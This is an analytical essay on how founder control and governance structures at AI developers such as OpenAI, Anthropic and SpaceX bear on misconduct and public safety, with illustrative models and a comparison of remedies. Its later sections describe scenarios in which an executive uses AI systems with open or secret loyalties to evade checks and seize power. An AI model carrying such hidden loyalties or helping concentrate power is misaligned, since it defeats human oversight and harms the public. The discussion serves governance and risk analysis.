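| OpenAI | The foundation | The company's board | Altman: no equity from the restructuring. Foundation: all board appointments, about 26% of equity in October 2025 | A change to the foundation's special rights |
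| Alibaba | Shareholders, but the partnership nominates most directors | The board | One vote per share | A 95% vote at a shareholders' meeting |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Liang, through his majority | Liang: about 84% in early 2025 | Liang giving up his majority |

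## What the evidence implies for AI developers

At most of the leading AI developers, outside shareholders cannot remove the people in charge. Judging how much that matters requires several inferences from ordinary companies, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

### How often misconduct starts and how long it lasts

Counts of restatements and penalties measure how often misconduct comes to light. The power to remove a leader may matter more for how long it continues. Suppose that serious misconduct begins at a company at a rate of λ per year and lasts *D* years on average. Over the long run, it is under way for this fraction of the time:

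λ*D* / (1 + λ*D*)

If a company has a 1% chance of starting misconduct each year, which is an invented figure, it spends about 2% of its time in misconduct when each episode lasts two years and about 7% when each lasts eight. Weak removal powers could therefore nearly quadruple the time a company spends in misconduct by letting episodes last longer, even if they never caused anybody to start.

Founder control might also change how often misconduct starts, in either direction. The rates and durations in this table are invented too.

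| Yearly rate at which misconduct begins | Chance that it begins within ten years | Time under way if it lasts two years | Time under way if it lasts eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 3% | 11% |
| 2% | 18% | 4% | 14% |

If serious misconduct begins at 1% of ordinary companies each year, a founder-controlled company with the same rate has about a 10% chance of it beginning within ten years. If control doubles the rate, the chance is about 18%. The research doesn't establish which figure is closer. In most tests on US companies, accounts were at least as reliable where shares carried unequal votes, so even the figure in the top row is possible, though those tests could have missed misconduct that was never discovered.

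The evidence on duration is thinner still, because the studies of chief executives' tenure did not isolate dismissals for misconduct. Duration also has two parts, the time until someone discovers the misconduct and the time from then until someone stops it. The power to vote out a leader shortens only the second part directly. If six of the eight years pass before discovery, halving the remaining two reduces the share of time that misconduct is under way only from 7.4% to 6.5%. At Adelphia, the founding family lost control eight weeks after the first disclosure, but by then the fraud had gone on for years.

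How long a founder stays in control matters most when harm builds up gradually. A founder who diverts $50 million a year costs the company $100 million in two years and $400 million in eight. But if a developer releases a model that helps somebody cause a disaster, dismissing the chief executive a month later will not undo the damage. Preventing that kind of harm requires somebody who can block the release beforehand.

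### Whose losses the studies count

Research on dual-class shares mostly measures losses to shareholders, and the standard criticisms of founder control at AI developers focus on the same losses. Bebchuk and Kastiel object that SpaceX's charter lets Elon Musk take for himself business opportunities that come to the company, that he may spend as much time as he likes on other work, and that the prospectus does not disclose who would inherit his control. All three problems could hurt investors, but none concerns the harm that the company's AI might do to people who own no shares.

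Suppose that releasing a model early would bring a developer $1 billion, after any fines and damages it expects to pay, and impose expected losses of $10 billion on other people. Shareholders with equal votes would together gain $1 billion. A founder with 9% of the equity would gain $90 million, and one with 60% would gain $600 million. All of them have a financial reason to go ahead, and a larger stake would strengthen the founder's. The inequality that links small stakes to bad decisions leaves out the $10 billion because it compares the controller's private benefit only with the loss to shareholders.

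One share, one vote would therefore do little to protect the public. Large index funds might object, because they also own shares in companies that the model could damage. But people could bear much of the $10 billion as workers, patients or citizens rather than as shareholders.

The release might also be legal, in which case it would not count as misconduct. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argued that ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He thinks it is unlikely to be enough for AI companies.

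*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation partly addresses this gap. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider the public, so the people affected have to rely on the directors' judgement.

The findings on agency costs apply more directly. Investors in a developer whose leader has secure control and a small stake have the same reasons as other shareholders to worry about excessive pay, poor acquisitions and wasteful spending. It is plausible that directors who do not question a founder's acquisitions will not question a safety report either, but none of the studies tested this.

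### Whether protection from investors favours safety

Founder control might protect the public if the pressure to take risks comes mainly from investors. Shareholders with the power to vote out a leader might use it after an expensive delay to test a model. Popular AI suggests that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns.

A controlling founder with a small stake also loses less money by being cautious. If a delay reduces a developer's value by $10 billion, a founder with 40% of the equity loses $4 billion, while one with 2% loses $200 million. So although small stakes worry investors, they make it easier for a founder to give up profit for safety.

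Super-voting shares leave a leader as free to be reckless as to be cautious, because they protect someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated just as well as someone who takes them seriously. Adams and Ferreira similarly argue that an arrangement that protects founders whose vision is right also protects those whose vision is wrong. The safety argument for founder control therefore depends on who the leader is, and on whether that person's judgement stays good for as long as the control lasts.

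There is also no guarantee that cautious people will end up in charge. Amodei has said that there is "a certain randomness" to who leads the fastest-growing AI companies, and that he was somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was concentrating there. Fortune (2026) reported his comments in February, eight months before Anthropic proposed to give its founders 50.1% of general votes.

A founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss still faces other commercial pressures, including paying for computing, keeping staff and competing with rivals. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses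 to sell shares, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave in a crisis, but it does suggest that the company still cared what investors thought despite founder control.

Financial data are also a poor guide to founders' motives. The private benefit that a founder values most may be power, or progress towards a personal mission. Pay data would not show this, nor would share prices where super-voting stock does not trade. According to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026), Amodei's stake, then reported as about 2%, was among the smallest of any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away most of their equity, so a study of pay and share sales might find hardly any private benefits even if they valued control itself very highly.

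Musk has been more explicit about wanting control for reasons other than money. Adams and Ferreira recall that when he demanded more influence at Tesla, he said he was not comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted". The remark could express a wish for power or a fear of what somebody else would do with the robots, and a study of executive pay would not measure either motive.

The argument for protecting leaders from investors doesn't justify protecting them from everyone. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors with the right incentives for decisions whose consequences "reach far beyond Anthropic". If profit-seeking shareholders are the problem, trustees with no stake in the profits can protect a cautious leader from them and still arrange the dismissal of a reckless one. A founder's super-voting shares offer the same protection from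 shareholders but no way to dismiss a reckless founder.

### Few developers and unusual overseers

AI developers are also larger than the companies in most of the research. SpaceX listed at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. No company was worth that much in 2003, the last year covered by the main tests of pay and acquisitions. Results from family newspapers and cable companies may still apply to a company that large, but nobody has been able to check.

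There are also too few AI developers for their own record to be good evidence. If misconduct begins at a rate of 1% or 2% a year, as assumed earlier, and each company's risk is independent of the others', the chance of no case in ten years among the seven developers compared earlier is 49% at the lower rate and 24% at the higher one. A decade without a case would be weak evidence that founder control is safe, because it is only about twice as likely at the lower rate. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one case is slightly more than half. If a single case could do great harm to the public, that chance matters more than the risk at any one company.

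Dual-class studies also offer little guidance on non-profit and trust overseers. Most critics fear that these bodies are too weak. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said outsiders can hardly judge OpenAI's governance because companies have to disclose little about it. She also worried that foundation directors who also sit on the company's board would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to limit this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

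Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, worries that too little constrains the overseers themselves. According to Fortune (2026), he argued in June that OpenAI's current directors are hardly more constrained than those who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. He doubts that they will do anything drastic soon, partly because Altman selected them, but says the arrangement has to work over the long term. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, name the problem after the ice cream maker, whose independent board fought its corporate owner over the brand's social mission.

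Both criticisms can be right. Today's directors may be too close to a chief executive to act, and their successors may have great power and answer to nobody. Outside shareholders, by contrast, lose money on their own shares after a foolish dismissal, which makes them careful with the company's value but not necessarily with the public's safety.

### Company control and the abuse of advanced AI

The fear that control of an AI company could lead to much wider power dates from OpenAI's early years. In 2017, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would be "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* quotes the email from court documents and argues that OpenAI's founders chose a non-profit structure partly to avoid this danger.

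Amodei ranks AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies have the computing power, the best models and the expertise to use them. Some also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* explains why such power might escape the usual checks. Even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and soldiers, officials and employees can refuse those orders or report them. Sufficiently advanced AI systems, loyal to one person or a small group, could replace many of those people. Their loyalties might be open or secret, and Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project would be the most likely to benefit from secret ones.

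The main informal check on AI companies' leaders is their employees' ability to leave. OpenAI's employees were able to bring back its ousted chief executive in 2023 because the company could not function without them. By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The companies still need their staff, but a threat to leave would carry less weight if AI could do most of their work. Since staff can also use this power to protect a leader, as they did at OpenAI, losing it would not always make a leader safer from removal, but it would make a leader with voting control less dependent on anyone else's consent.

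Members of the AI Futures Project guess that the chance of a company's chief executive using AI to become a dictator is between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not escape human control. Their scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that others cannot reliably check those goals, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants to seize power. The project acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, since developers who cannot check an AI's goals may struggle to set them. It also says that a seizure of power would be harder if several developers stayed close in AI capability.

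Another reason for doubt is that companies, as Amodei points out, lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so many of the steps needed to build an autocracy would be illegal or very suspicious. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves. The New Republic accepts that Amodei may sincerely believe his own warnings, but argues that such warnings let him and Altman present themselves as the only people who understand their products well enough to say how to regulate them.

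Voting control also matters only indirectly in these scenarios, through its effect on who can dismiss an executive and who chooses the directors responsible for supervision. The danger comes from the executive's access to the company's most capable systems, and a hired chief executive with no shares could have the same access. A company can also abuse its power when no one holds voting control. Shareholders elected the directors of the East India Company, which Amodei cites as a business that took on some of the powers of a state.

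### What each remedy would address

Proposals to limit founder control therefore address different problems, and some would do little about the risks particular to AI.

| Remedy | What it would address | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset on super-voting shares | Founders who stay on after their judgement or incentives have declined | Harm before the sunset, and pressure from investors after it |
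| Minimum equity stake | Waste and other decisions that cost shareholders much more than they bring the founder | Harm to the public, and founders who want power or a mission more than money |
| Independent power to remove leaders | Misconduct or recklessness that continues after somebody discovers it | Hidden misconduct, and harm that happens quickly |
| Independent power to stop a release | A dangerous decision, without the need to dismiss anyone | Misuse of a model inside the company |
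| Outside regulation | Harm to the public, whoever controls the company | Most losses to shareholders, and abuse by the government itself |

A seven-year sunset, the longest that the Council of Institutional Investors accepts, would have left the founders of SpaceX and Anthropic in control until 2033. In June 2026, Amodei thought that another year or two of recent trends would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If that forecast is roughly right, a sunset designed for ordinary technology companies would take effect after many of the most important decisions. Regulators could require an earlier date, but Adams and Ferreira note that founders who cannot keep unequal votes may raise less money from public investors. Companies that stay private disclose less, though few AI developers could easily do without public capital.

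Requiring founders to hold a minimum stake would help investors more than anyone else. A founder with a larger stake bears more of the cost of waste, but also gains more from a release that is profitable and dangerous. The requirement would also conflict with some founders' philanthropy. Anthropic's founders would already fall just short of a 10% minimum, and the donations they have pledged would take them much further below it.

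An independent body with power over the leaders serves the public's interests better if it knows what is happening and is willing to act. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and noted that the founders helped select the first ones. An independent body could also do little about misconduct that nobody reported to it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article, proposes requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. That could give directors better information, although a controlling founder might still choose the committee's members.

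Stopping a release is easier than dismissing a chief executive because it does not put the whole company at risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop releases under an agreement with California's attorney general, even if a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But under OpenAI's internal rules, the chief executive or somebody the company designates first decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee must be ready to overrule Altman. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that management defer to the board on such decisions.

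Outside regulation is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on who owns or runs the company. Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, but the proposal would also restrict his own company.

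Rules of this kind can be justified without proof that dual-class companies commit more fraud, since a developer whose shares all carry equal votes could release the same model. But legislation can take years, and a government that can block models could abuse that power. Amodei therefore wants limits on the grounds for blocking a model and safeguards against political favouritism. He also thinks AI companies need more separation of powers than other businesses, because he doesn't think it is safe to leave the technology entirely to companies or entirely to governments.

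A rule about releases would not stop an executive from misusing an unreleased model. To prevent such misuse, the AI Futures Project proposes overseeing everyone at the leading developers, including the chief executive, through systems that no single person can disable or fully understand. Forethought recommends government oversight and several independent suppliers of AI, so that no company's leader could control all the most capable systems.
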